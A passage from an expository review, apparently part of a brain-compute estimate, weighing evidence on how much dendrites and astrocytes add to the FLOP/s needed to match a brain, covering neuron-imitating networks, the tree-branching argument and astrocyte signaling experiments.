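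Experiments in brain slices showed that a single dendritic branch can respond more strongly or more weakly depending on the order of its inputs. But the experimenters chose that order, and the slices could not show whether inputs in a living brain arrive in sequence along a branch. The branches also had a fixed preference for sequences running inward, toward the cell body. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* argues that a neuron able to recognize arbitrary sequences would have to learn to favor outward ones too, and uses a model to show how changes in its synapses could allow this.

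### Human dendrites and the XOR function

Almost everything known about active dendrites came from rodents until Gidon and colleagues studied tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumors. They placed electrodes on the cell body and main dendrite of neurons in layers 2 and 3, which are unusually thick in the human cortex. Injecting current into the dendrite produced a kind of calcium spike that nobody had described.

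An ordinary spike is about the same size however strong the input that triggers it. These calcium spikes were largest when the current only just reached the threshold, and stronger currents made them smaller. According to the curve fitted to the data, a current 39% above threshold reduces the spike to about 37% of its maximum. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes injected into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but larger currents did not.

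This property would allow a dendrite to compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which means responding to input X alone or input Y alone but not to both. A point neuron with a threshold can't do this, because if X and Y are each strong enough to make it fire, their sum will also make it fire. Textbooks have therefore used XOR as an example of a problem that requires a network with more than one layer.

Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the XOR function in a computer model, not in the tissue. They gave a simulated neuron two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of its dendrite. Either group alone triggered a large dendritic spike, and both together produced a much smaller one. Adding inhibitory synapses to the combined input restored the spike, so inhibition made the dendrite more active.

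The recordings also limit what the model can show about a whole cell. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire. Of the 12 cells whose repeated dendritic spikes did make it fire, only four fired less as the dendritic current rose. An electrode supplied that current, so the recordings do not show what combinations of natural inputs would do. Matthew Larkum, who led the work, acknowledged in an account published by ECN Berlin, a neuroscience center, that researchers did not know how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

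### Dendritic spikes in living animals

Researchers had doubted for decades whether dendrites behave the same way in brain slices as in living animals. A slice lacks most of a neuron's usual inputs and the chemical signals that adjust its channels, and either difference could change how readily a dendrite spikes. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (Helmchen, Svoboda and colleagues, 1999) described the role of dendritic calcium spikes in the intact cortex as unclear, then reported evidence of the spikes in living rats during whisker stimulation. Recording from a thin branch in a moving animal is difficult because movement tends to destroy a dendrite that an electrode has pierced.

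In *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (2017), Moore, Ravassard and colleagues recorded the voltage of dendrites without piercing them. They used nine rats with implanted tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally pick up the spikes of nearby cells from outside. Glial cells grow around such implants, and on 25 of 194 tetrodes they seem to have sealed a dendrite against the tips of the wires. The wires could then record the dendrite's own voltage, in some cases for four days.

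During deep sleep these dendrites produced 7.1 spikes per second, compared with 1.6 for the cell bodies recorded nearby. When the rats ran about, the rates were 12.8 for dendrites and 2.0 for the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons. Moore and colleagues describe the difference as fivefold in sleep and tenfold during exploration, the source of the common claim that dendrites spike 5 to 10 times as much as cell bodies. But their rates for running differ by a factor of only 6.4.

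Spiking in some of the dendrites varied with how the rat was moving. In a region involved in planning movement, 10 of 24 dendrites and 146 of 245 cell bodies showed this pattern. Spiking in the cell bodies tended to match the rat's movements about 140 milliseconds later, while spiking in the dendrites showed no clear tendency to precede the movements it matched. Moore and colleagues suggest that neurons turn information about the present into predictions, but these correlations do not establish that the rats used the dendritic spikes.

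A larger problem with comparing the rates is that the cell bodies belonged to other neurons, so nobody knows how often the recorded dendrites' own cells were firing. Moore and colleagues also identified the dendrites from the shape of their spikes and from computer models, without seeing them. The rates are still the best evidence from freely moving animals that dendrites are very active. Moore and colleagues add that dendritic spikes could account for most of the energy neural tissue uses. If so, the spikes presumably benefit the animal, since energy is scarce in the brain.

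Wong-Campos and colleagues got a very different result when they recorded from several branches and the cell body of the same neuron. They gave neurons in the mouse cortex a molecule whose brightness changes with voltage, and filmed them through a window in the skull. In awake mice, a typical dendrite had 3.25 brief local spikes per minute and 77 that had traveled back from the cell body, or about one local spike for every 24 from the cell body. Moore and colleagues had found several dendritic spikes for every one at a cell body. None of the local spikes Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded triggered a spike at the cell body.

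The voltage in different branches also rose and fell together. In awake mice, the correlation between branches more than 300 micrometers apart was 0.50. Measurement noise would have limited it to about 0.85 even if the voltages had been identical. When the experimenters used light to stimulate one branch, the effect stayed mostly in that branch, so they concluded that the branches behaved alike mainly because they were receiving similar inputs, rather than because the dendrites form a single electrical unit. Branches can apparently hold different voltages, but they seldom did so while the mice sat quietly.

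The two studies used different species, methods and conditions, and Moore and colleagues probably recorded from more distant branches. Wong-Campos and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to other kinds of neuron or to animals engaged in a task. Even in their mice, the dendrites were not always passive. A puff of air on the whiskers raised the voltage across the dendrites for about 400 milliseconds, possibly because of NMDA receptors.

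### Dendrites that lag and lead the cell body

*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built around the task that those experiments lacked. The team, led by Attila Losonczy, imaged voltage in the dendrites and cell bodies of CA3 neurons while mice moved through a virtual environment to find drops of water. Many of these neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

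In familiar surroundings, the dendrites generally matched the cell body. When the experimenters moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that these slower dendrites were the ones farther from the cell body. But in a completely new environment, some dendrites changed first, and the cell body adopted the new pattern only after the mouse had explored repeatedly (UT Southwestern, *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests*, 2026). Dendrites tuned to the same places also stayed coordinated during bursts of hippocampal activity while the animals rested.

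Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* calls the new study the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently of the cell body. Moore and colleagues had inferred in 2017 that the two were partly separate, but had not recorded both in the same neuron. The new study also links the separation to specific changes in the animal's situation, which experiments on slices or quiet mice could not do. It does not estimate how much computing power neuroscientists had overlooked.

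It is also uncertain whether the dendrites did the computing. CA3 neurons connect densely to one another, and the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau told Mesa that some of what looks like computation within a dendrite could come from the surrounding network. If a branch's inputs change, the branch will change before the cell body does, even if it only passes those inputs on. To rule this out, researchers would have to record a branch's inputs along with its voltage, or interfere with the branch itself.

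In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) reported less independence in the same cell type. They imaged calcium in mice navigating a virtual environment and found that activity in the dendrites was generally synchronous with the cell body, though less so at greater distances. But calcium is an imperfect guide to voltage. Wong-Campos and colleagues estimate that calcium spreads about 2 micrometers along a dendrite in a tenth of a second, while voltage spreads about 200. Small differences in voltage can also cause large differences in calcium, so branches may look more independent in calcium recordings than they are electrically.

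An experiment that altered dendrites in living mice gives better evidence that their partial independence affects what a neuron does. In *Compartment-specific tuning of dendritic feature selectivity by intracellular Ca2+ release*, O'Hare and colleagues (2022) changed single neurons in CA1, a neighboring part of the hippocampus, to increase the effect of calcium released from stores inside the cell. The dendrites' activity then followed the cell body's more closely, and the neurons responded to wider areas of the animal's surroundings. The change in calcium could have affected the cells in other ways, but the result fits the view that partly independent branches help a place cell respond to a precise location.

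Dendrites may also matter more for how a neuron learns than for how it combines inputs from moment to moment. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing a neuron to a deep artificial network does not show that dendrites are necessary, because such networks already work with point neurons. They argue that separate dendritic compartments give synapses local signals for correcting errors. In the mouse recordings by Wong-Campos and colleagues, when a neuron began to fire rapidly, the first spike reached the distant dendrites at about half the size of later ones. This suggests that a burst would change distant synapses more effectively than a single spike.

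## How many operations dendritic computation costs

Researchers have tried to measure dendritic computation in several ways. Some estimate how large an artificial network must be to reproduce the output of one neuron. Others train a model neuron on increasingly hard tasks, or test whether networks of complex units outperform networks of simple units. Only the size of the artificial network translates directly into FLOP/s, but press accounts often present it as a measure of what the neuron can do.

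A neuron can be hard to imitate without being able to do anything difficult. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do the supercomputer's other work. A task can also be impressive for a neuron but trivial for a computer. For example, no point neuron with a threshold can tell whether an odd number of its ten inputs are active, but a computer can work it out in nine operations. Even a neuron that is both hard to imitate and good at such tasks might add little to a brain if a network of simpler cells would do as well with the same resources.

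### Networks that imitate a neuron

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel used networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron across a wide variety of input patterns. A network with one layer, which is essentially a point neuron, explained 82% of the variation in the output. A network with two layers, in which each branch transforms the sum of its own inputs before the cell body adds up the results, explained 94%. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues used only a single transformation, applied to the sum of all the inputs, to predict the voltage of a model neuron with over 90% accuracy for inputs like those in a living animal.

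Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, set the stricter target of predicting every spike to the millisecond. They started from an existing model of a large pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of the rat cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each piece of dendrite and 1,278 synaptic inputs. They fed it random spikes and trained artificial networks to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The only network that fitted the pyramidal neuron well was a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each. This type of network applies the same filters to a sliding window of recent input.

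This network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.9911 on predicting spikes. The score is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond that contains one than in a random millisecond that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Nearly all of the 1,000 milliseconds in a second contain no spike, so with a score of 0.9911 the network rates about nine empty milliseconds per second as more likely to contain a spike than a typical millisecond that does.

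Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. A network needed only four hidden units to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses. Only a whole tree of branches with NMDA receptors required the large network. The abstract of the 2021 journal version, which a poster quotes in the forum thread *Two different coordinate systems feed the same neuron*, gives a range of five to eight layers. It also reports that the network handled inputs very unlike those it was trained on.

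### Scaling the imitation to a brain

Carlsmith calculated the computation needed to run the seven-layer network for every neuron in the brain. For each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each with an addition. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. Together, the multiplications and additions come to about 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range for spike counting. It is also above 1e21 FLOP/s, which he gave less than a 10% chance of being necessary.

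Two older estimates had also reached high totals by allowing for dendrites. Kurzweil raised his upper bound to 1e19 by applying a factor of 1,000, which he assumed rather than measured. In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated about 1e21 FLOP/s by likening the processing inside a neuron to a convolutional network. His figure is close to 2e21, but it corroborates that figure only weakly because both depend on how much arithmetic convolutional networks use.

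Carlsmith found the work by Beniaguev and colleagues suggestive but did not treat it as strong evidence. It was new and unpublished at the time, it required very precise predictions of both voltage and spikes, and a smaller network might also have sufficed. Beniaguev and colleagues had themselves called the network's size an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, since their training might have missed a smaller solution and they had tried only two types of network. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

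The demand for precision is also questionable because the model neuron responds to every spike that arrives, while real synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. The same input spikes can therefore produce different outputs at different times. A brain with such cells may not depend on the exact millisecond of every spike. If it doesn't, some of the seven-layer network's arithmetic reproduces details that don't affect behavior.

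The figure of 2e21 could also be too low. Real neurons may be more complex than the model, a faithful copy might need finer time steps, and the calculation leaves out learning. For Carlsmith, dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about the computation needed to determine when neurons fire.

### A network a thousand times smaller

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same data with a far smaller network. A convolutional network keeps no memory from one millisecond to the next, so it has to recompute everything from a window of past inputs. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries forward about 20 numbers, each fading at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these numbers using their current values and the latest inputs. The predicted voltage and spike probability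 are weighted sums of the updated numbers.

This version has about 53,000 adjustable parameters and scores above 0.991 on spikes, the standard that Beniaguev and colleagues had set with about 10 million parameters. A version that needs only 8,104 parameters first adds up neighboring inputs in 45 groups that stand for branches, then passes only the 45 totals to the small network. With 15 memory units and fewer synapses per branch, 5,329 parameters were enough to score 0.9915. Predictions became worse when the experimenters ignored which inputs were neighbors on the dendrite, so the grouping has to follow the cell's anatomy.

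Spieler and colleagues conclude that inputs add up almost linearly within a branch, and that the complexity comes from how the branches combine. Their comparison with simple models shows that this complexity is real. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data scored only 0.9117. This means that in each second, it gives about 88 milliseconds without a spike a higher spike probability than a typical millisecond with one, compared with about 9 for the ELM neuron.

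Each of these networks uses every parameter about once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition, so the FLOP/s per neuron are roughly 2,000 times the number of parameters. For the convolutional network, this rule gives the same 2e10 FLOP/s as Carlsmith's calculation. For the ELM neuron, it leaves out some minor steps, such as making the effect of each input fade, but including them would less than double the result. The LSTM in the table is a standard network with memory that Spieler and colleagues used for comparison.

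| Network imitating the cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons | FLOP/s for 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (2020) | about 1e7 | 2e10 | 2e21 | 3e20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 | 9e18 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 | 2e18 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 | 2.6e17 |
| ELM neuron with branches, smallest | 5,329 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 | 1.7e17 |

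The estimate falls by a factor of more than 1,000 between the first row and the fourth, but the simulated cell, its inputs and the required accuracy stayed the same. Only the network used to imitate the cell changed. Most of the 2e21 FLOP/s was therefore due to using a convolutional network rather than to the dendrites themselves.

A programmer could reduce the computation further. More than half of the 8,104 parameters are the strengths of individual synapses. Since the effects of all inputs fade at the same rate and each branch only adds them up, a computer can keep one running total per branch and process a synapse only when a spike arrives there. That leaves about 3,600 parameters to use every millisecond, or roughly 7e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain and 1e17 for the cortex.

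The last column counts only neurons in the cortex, which lowers every total by a factor of about six. This is reasonable because the model is of a large cortical pyramidal cell, while most neurons outside the cortex are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a few short dendrites each. Leaving out the granule cells slightly understates the total, as does leaving out the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, which have enormous dendritic trees but are few. But many cortical neurons are smaller than the modeled cell, so even the last column may assume too much computation for the typical neuron.

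Other considerations could raise the estimate. An average cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, while the model has 1,278 inputs. More synapses would add little computation to a program that handles them only when spikes arrive, but more branches would require a larger network. The estimate also depends on how much error is acceptable. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) reports that the error in predicting this cell's voltage keeps shrinking as the ELM neuron grows, with no obvious point at which the model has fully captured the cell. The largest version, with 100 memory units, scored 0.9938 on spikes and has roughly ten times as many parameters as the version that scored 0.9915. Requiring the higher score would therefore make the estimate about ten times as large, and the data don't show which score a brain needs.

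### The limit set by the shape of the tree

Dario Amodei, who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, gave Carlsmith a more general argument that dendrites can't add very much. He suggested that many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up some of a neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input passes down a single path to the cell body. A tree cannot have more branching points than tips, so the number of these nonlinear functions cannot exceed the number of inputs.

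If a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If the same inputs are divided among ten branches, each branch uses 110 FLOP to add up its 100 inputs and apply its own nonlinear function. The cell body uses another 20 FLOP to add the ten results and apply a final function. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more than for the point neuron, although the branched neuron can respond to combinations of inputs that the point neuron cannot distinguish.

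Each extra branch adds 11 FLOP, 10 for its function and 1 for adding the result at the cell body. At the limit of 1,000 branches, dendrites would add only 11,000 FLOP, about 11 times what the point neuron takes. This limit assumes that dendrites form a tree in which each input arrives at only one branch. If every branch could receive every input, as units in an artificial network often do, the number of additions would grow much faster.

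Carlsmith also explains that this argument isn't conclusive, because the example assumes that the point neuron processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step, whereas spike-counting estimates include an input only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, so the point neuron needs only about 1 FLOP per millisecond. If 100 branches each have to apply a nonlinear function every millisecond, even at 1 FLOP per function, they need 100 times as much computation as processing the spikes does, and 1,000 branches need 1,000 times as much.

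At 1,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and 1 FLOP per spike, 1e11 neurons need 1e14 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 100 or 1,000 to account for dendritic computation gives 1e16 or 1e17, which is still within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. The top of that range already allows enough FLOP per spike to cover many simple models of dendrites. If each function took 10 FLOP, 1,000 branches would bring the total to 1e18, which is above the range.

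A model of a neuron probably needs far fewer than 1,000 branches. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, recalled estimates by Mel that about five were enough. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that in a model of a human neuron from layers 2 and 3, about 25 places on the dendrites could produce NMDA spikes at the same time without interfering with one another, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. If each place counts as a branch that needs 11 FLOP every millisecond, dendrites add about 3e5 FLOP/s per neuron. That comes to 3e16 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, or 4e15 for the cortex alone.

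The ELM neuron needs about 60 times as much arithmetic as the simple tree. It applies only about 60 nonlinear functions per millisecond, which is in line with Amodei's argument. Nearly all of its arithmetic goes into connecting every branch total and memory unit with every hidden unit, which a tree would not allow. Some of those connections may be unnecessary, though nobody has shown how few would be enough. Others may stand in for processes that the tree argument leaves out, such as voltage that spreads back from the cell body into the branches, or NMDA currents that last for tens of milliseconds and so give each branch a short memory.

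The experts Carlsmith consulted mostly sympathized with the tree argument, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not convinced that treating dendrites as small multilayer networks settles how much computation they need. Songting Li and colleagues, however, showed in 2019 that a point neuron with one additional current, representing interactions between inputs, could reproduce the voltage at the cell body of a neuron with complex dendrites. The evidence therefore supports a range from almost no added computation to about 1e18 FLOP/s, and the 2e21 FLOP/s derived from the convolutional network is no longer a reasonable central estimate for dendrites.

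### Tasks that one neuron can perform

A neuron can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions that the seven-layer network imitating it could learn, because much less of the neuron can change. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the network's input layer corresponds to synapses, which experience can alter. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. The network has roughly 9 million weights, whereas a neuron with 1,278 synapses can adjust only 1,278 strengths.

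They therefore proposed a direct test: teaching a model neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models can. Christiano was very skeptical that a biological neuron could do it.

The first attempts gave mixed results. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) used the same detailed model of a layer 5 cell as Beniaguev and colleagues. It trained the cell's excitatory synapses with the standard rule for a perceptron, a point neuron with a threshold and adjustable weights. One task was to fire for some input patterns and not for others, and another was to tell two patterns apart after noise had corrupted them. On these tasks, the detailed cell did about as well as a point neuron, even though it takes a seven-layer network to imitate.

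Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording were more optimistic. In 2021 they published a model that represented a neuron's dendrites as a tree of simple units, each of which combined two inputs and applied a nonlinear function. They trained the tree to classify images, and it did well on standard sets of small pictures such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Performance improved when the same input reached several branches, as happens when one neuron makes more than one synapse on another. But the tree was an artificial network that left out most of a neuron's electrical behavior, so the results show what branching allows without establishing what a cell with real channels and synapses can do.

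*What can a neuron compute* (2026) returns to a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell with a better training method, called TwinProp. When an ordinary simulation of a neuron produces the wrong output, it is hard to find out which synapses to change. TwinProp uses a "digital twin", an artificial network that imitates the neuron to the millisecond. Because the twin is an artificial network, a computer can work backward through it from an error to the inputs and calculate how a small change in the strength or position of each synapse would have affected the output. TwinProp then uses these results to adjust the synapses in the detailed model.

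Trained this way, the single model neuron classified natural images and sounds far more accurately than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR, random yes-or-no functions of its inputs, and 10-bit parity, which requires telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are active. Parity is especially hard for a point neuron because changing any one input reverses the correct answer. Harder tasks used nonlinear processes across more of the dendrites, and performance dropped markedly when the experimenters removed those processes or simplified the dendrites' shape.

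This makes it likely that Moldwin and Segev's neuron was limited by its training. Their rule adjusted the strengths of excitatory synapses as if the cell were a perceptron, whereas TwinProp can also move synapses to places where they interact usefully. TwinProp shows that good synaptic settings exist, but it relies on a digital twin, which a real neuron lacks, so it does not show that neurons in a living brain find those settings. Bicknell and Häusser (2021) described it as unknown whether neurons can learn to use their dendrites' computing power, and derived a learning rule from the physics of dendritic cables to investigate this in a detailed model.

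The success is also weak evidence about FLOP/s. An ordinary small network that recognizes handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one per pixel), 100 hidden units and ten outputs. It takes about 1.6e5 FLOP per picture, or 1.6e6 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. That is a tenth of the FLOP/s needed for the ELM neuron with branches and about one ten-thousandth of the FLOP/s needed for the convolutional network. Computing parity takes nine operations. If every neuron in the brain did nothing harder than classify ten digits a second, a computer could replace all 1e11 of them with 1.6e17 FLOP/s.

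The ELM neuron can perform much harder tasks than a cortical neuron is known to perform. In one task, it received two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and had to output their sum. In another, it received an image of more than 16,000 pixels, one pixel at a time, and had to classify whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77% of the time on this task, compared with 50% for guessing. But Spieler and colleagues used 100 to 150 memory units for these tasks, while imitating the cortical cell takes about 20. They warn against drawing direct conclusions about what biological neurons can learn.

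### Human neurons and rat neurons

Most of these results come from models of rat neurons, so a human brain might need more computation than they imply. In July 2026, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev, London and Segev, published a comparison of human and rodent cortical neurons in *PNAS*. They used a network of the same size to imitate each cell and measured its error, rather than looking for the smallest network that could imitate each one. According to their data page, *FCI neuron TCNs*, they tested 24 model neurons with a convolutional network of three layers and 128 channels, and adjusted the test data so that every cell fired once per second on average.

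They turned the errors into a "functional complexity index", which is half the base-10 logarithm of the number of milliseconds per second that contain no spike but look more like one than a typical real spike does. The index is 0.5 for a cell with 10 such milliseconds per second and 1 for a cell with 100. The human neurons were harder to imitate, which Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, attributes to their sprawling dendrites and more strongly reactive synapses.

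*The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), an account by the British Friends of the Hebrew University, equates being harder to imitate with being more computationally powerful. The index doesn't support that, since nobody trained the human cells to do anything. It also can't be converted into FLOP/s, because it measures the error of a small network, not the size of a network that would succeed. It uses a convolutional network, the type that exaggerated the computation in a rat neuron by a factor of 1,000, so it may again partly reflect how poorly that type suits neurons. The human model has 25 separate places for NMDA spikes and the rat model has 14, which suggests a smaller difference. By the tree argument, that difference would less than double the computation that dendrites add.

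### Whether complex units help a network

Even if dendrites make each neuron more powerful, a programmer trying to match the brain's abilities might do better to spend the same computation on a larger number of simple units than on complex ones. Spieler, Martius and Levina tested this with networks of ELM neurons, in which they could vary the number of units and the complexity of each unit separately. The tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text.

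Adding units improved the results, and so did making each unit more complex. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the best networks balanced the two, and networks with a few very complex units or many very simple ones did badly. When the parameter limit quadrupled on the text task, the best network grew in both respects, from 512 units with 15 memory units each to 1,024 with 25 each. A balance between the two was also best when the limit was on FLOP or running time.

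Their explanation treats each unit as a noisy channel that carries part of the information needed for the task. If N is the number of units, the useful information in a layer is

I = ½ × the sum, for i from 1 to N, of log2(1 + s / i^β)

Here s is the ratio of signal to noise in each unit, and β describes how much the units repeat one another. Making the units more complex raises s, because each can produce its part of the answer more accurately, but it leaves parameters for fewer units, which lowers N. Both changes give diminishing returns. Each added unit contributes less that is new, while the benefit of complexity shrinks because the logarithm grows slowly and s eventually stops rising. With suitable values for its constants, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured results.

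The 25 memory units in the best larger network are close to the roughly 20 needed to imitate a cortical neuron, but this similarity is weak evidence. The best number depends on the task and the parameter budget, and the network had about a thousand units, while the cortex has 16 billion neurons. The researchers' rule of thumb is that the number of memory units should grow with the square root of the number of units, but they expect it to fail once each unit is about as accurate as it can get, which happens at roughly 70 memory units in the text task. Beyond that point, only more units or better coordination among them should help. The researchers also tested only one family of models, and a limit on parameters is a poor guide to the energy limits under which the brain evolved.

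Other experiments suggest that dendrites help less when the network already has enough neurons and connections. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify images, giving the units either dendrites or only a cell body, with the same number of connections. Dendrites helped when there were few neurons. With 64 neurons and 1,200 connections each, the advantage was small under one rule for combining inputs and unclear under the other. The researchers also arranged the same 120 compartments in deeper trees, so that signals passed through more stages before reaching the cell body. The deeper trees were no better on clean images, but under one of the rules they were more robust to noise.

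Well-arranged wiring between neurons can also partly substitute for complexity within them. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) compared ELM networks whose inputs were arranged to suit the task, such as neighboring sound frequencies for recognizing speech, with ELM networks given the same number of inputs chosen at random. Networks of simple units did better with the arranged inputs. As the units became more complex, this advantage shrank on a gesture task and vanished on a spoken-digit task.

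These results give no reason to think that a computer must reproduce every neuron's dendrites to match the brain, since it can make up for simpler units by changing their number and wiring. But they also undermine the assumption that leaving dendrites out would save computation. If moderately complex units are the most efficient way to use a given number of FLOP, a network of point neurons would need more computation to reach the same performance, and an estimate that counts each of the brain's neurons as one point neuron would be too low. Nobody has yet measured this tradeoff in networks anywhere near the size of a cortex.

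## Glial cells and the compute budget

The estimates so far include only what neurons do. Among the brain's glia, astrocytes are the strongest candidates to add. These star-shaped cells have thin arms that wrap around synapses, where they can detect neurotransmitter and change how the synapse works.

### From glue to signaling cells

The word "glia" comes from the Greek for glue, because early anatomists thought the cells only held the brain together. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) reports that by the 1950s researchers knew that astrocytes absorb excess neurotransmitter, regulate potassium and supply neurons with substances they need for energy. A computer doesn't need to reproduce this maintenance.

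In 1989 Steve Finkbeiner, a graduate student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale, was studying whether the neurotransmitter glutamate could poison neurons. He had put astrocytes in the dish only to keep the neurons alive. When he added glutamate, a fluorescent dye showed waves of calcium passing from one astrocyte to the next. The team proposed in 1990 that networks of astrocytes might form a long-range signaling system.

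Researchers then had trouble getting the same cells to respond in living mice. Lights and whisker touches worked only sometimes. In 2013 and 2014, two teams found that startling the mouse worked reliably. A startle makes fibers from the brainstem release norepinephrine (noradrenaline) across the brain, which raises arousal.

### How an astrocyte affects a synapse

Signaling begins when a neurotransmitter or norepinephrine reaches receptors on the astrocyte's arms. *Characterization of the Astrocyte Calcium Response to Norepinephrine* describes how the receptors then usually cause the cell to make a messenger molecule, IP3, which opens channels in an internal store and releases calcium. The calcium may stay in one arm or spread through the whole cell. The astrocyte can then release chemicals called gliotransmitters, change how fast it removes neurotransmitter, or alter the concentration of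 ions around the neurons. Depending on the circumstances, this strengthens or weakens the synapse.

The fastest known responses in astrocytes follow neural activity by about 120 milliseconds, and a single stimulation of a synapse can trigger one. Other calcium signals take seconds or longer to develop, as Carlsmith notes, and some require sustained stimulation. Calcium waves travel at a few tens of micrometers per second, so they take several seconds to cross a tenth of a millimeter. By comparison, a spike affects the receiving neuron within milliseconds.

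A slow astrocyte signal shared by thousands of synapses would take little computation to reproduce, but fast responses that differ from one synapse to the next would take much more. Most of the evidence that astrocytes affect behavior comes from slow signals.

### Zebrafish that give up

In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues published an experiment on young zebrafish in virtual reality. A fish normally swims to hold its position in a current and judges its progress by sight. The experimenters held each fish still and moved its virtual surroundings so that it seemed to be losing ground however hard it swam. The fish swam harder at first, typically gave up after about 20 seconds, and later tried again.

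Neurons that release norepinephrine fired when the swimming failed, and calcium in the fish's astrocytes built up with the number of failed attempts. When the team disabled the astrocytes with a laser, the fish kept swimming. Activating the astrocytes made the fish stop right away. The astrocytes apparently accumulated evidence that swimming was futile, which is a computation in the ordinary sense, but a simple one. A computer could do it with a few operations per attempt, by keeping a running total that rises with each failure, fades over time and stops the swimming at a threshold.

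*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) traced the previously unknown chemical steps by which the astrocytes pass the signal on to neurons. Norepinephrine first makes the fish struggle harder, through receptors that do not depend on astrocytes. It also raises calcium in the astrocytes, which release ATP, a molecule better known for carrying energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cell convert the ATP to adenosine, which excites neurons that suppress swimming. A drug that blocked the astrocytes' response to norepinephrine left the initial struggle intact but reduced the passivity that followed.

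The sensor detected ATP but could not show which cells had released it, so the team looked for other evidence of its source. ATP rose after calcium rose in the astrocytes, and it accompanied every calcium event there, whereas calcium in neurons did not reliably predict it. Reducing the calcium response in astrocytes also reduced the ATP. Two ways of activating astrocytes raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons.

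These cells are radial astroglia, which resemble mammalian astrocytes but are not identical to them. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* found that the same norepinephrine neurons drive much of the astroglial response to low oxygen. This suggests that the neurons send a general signal about the animal's state rather than acting as a special mechanism for giving up.

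### Norepinephrine in mice and flies

Two other papers in the same 2025 issue of *Science* studied norepinephrine in mice and flies. The mouse experiments first appeared as a preprint by Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*. Neuroscientists had long known that norepinephrine weakens certain synapses in the hippocampus, and had assumed it acts on neurons directly. The team removed the relevant receptor from neurons in some mice and from astrocytes in others, then tested slices of their brains. Norepinephrine still weakened the synapses when neurons lacked the receptor, but had no effect on them when astrocytes lacked it.

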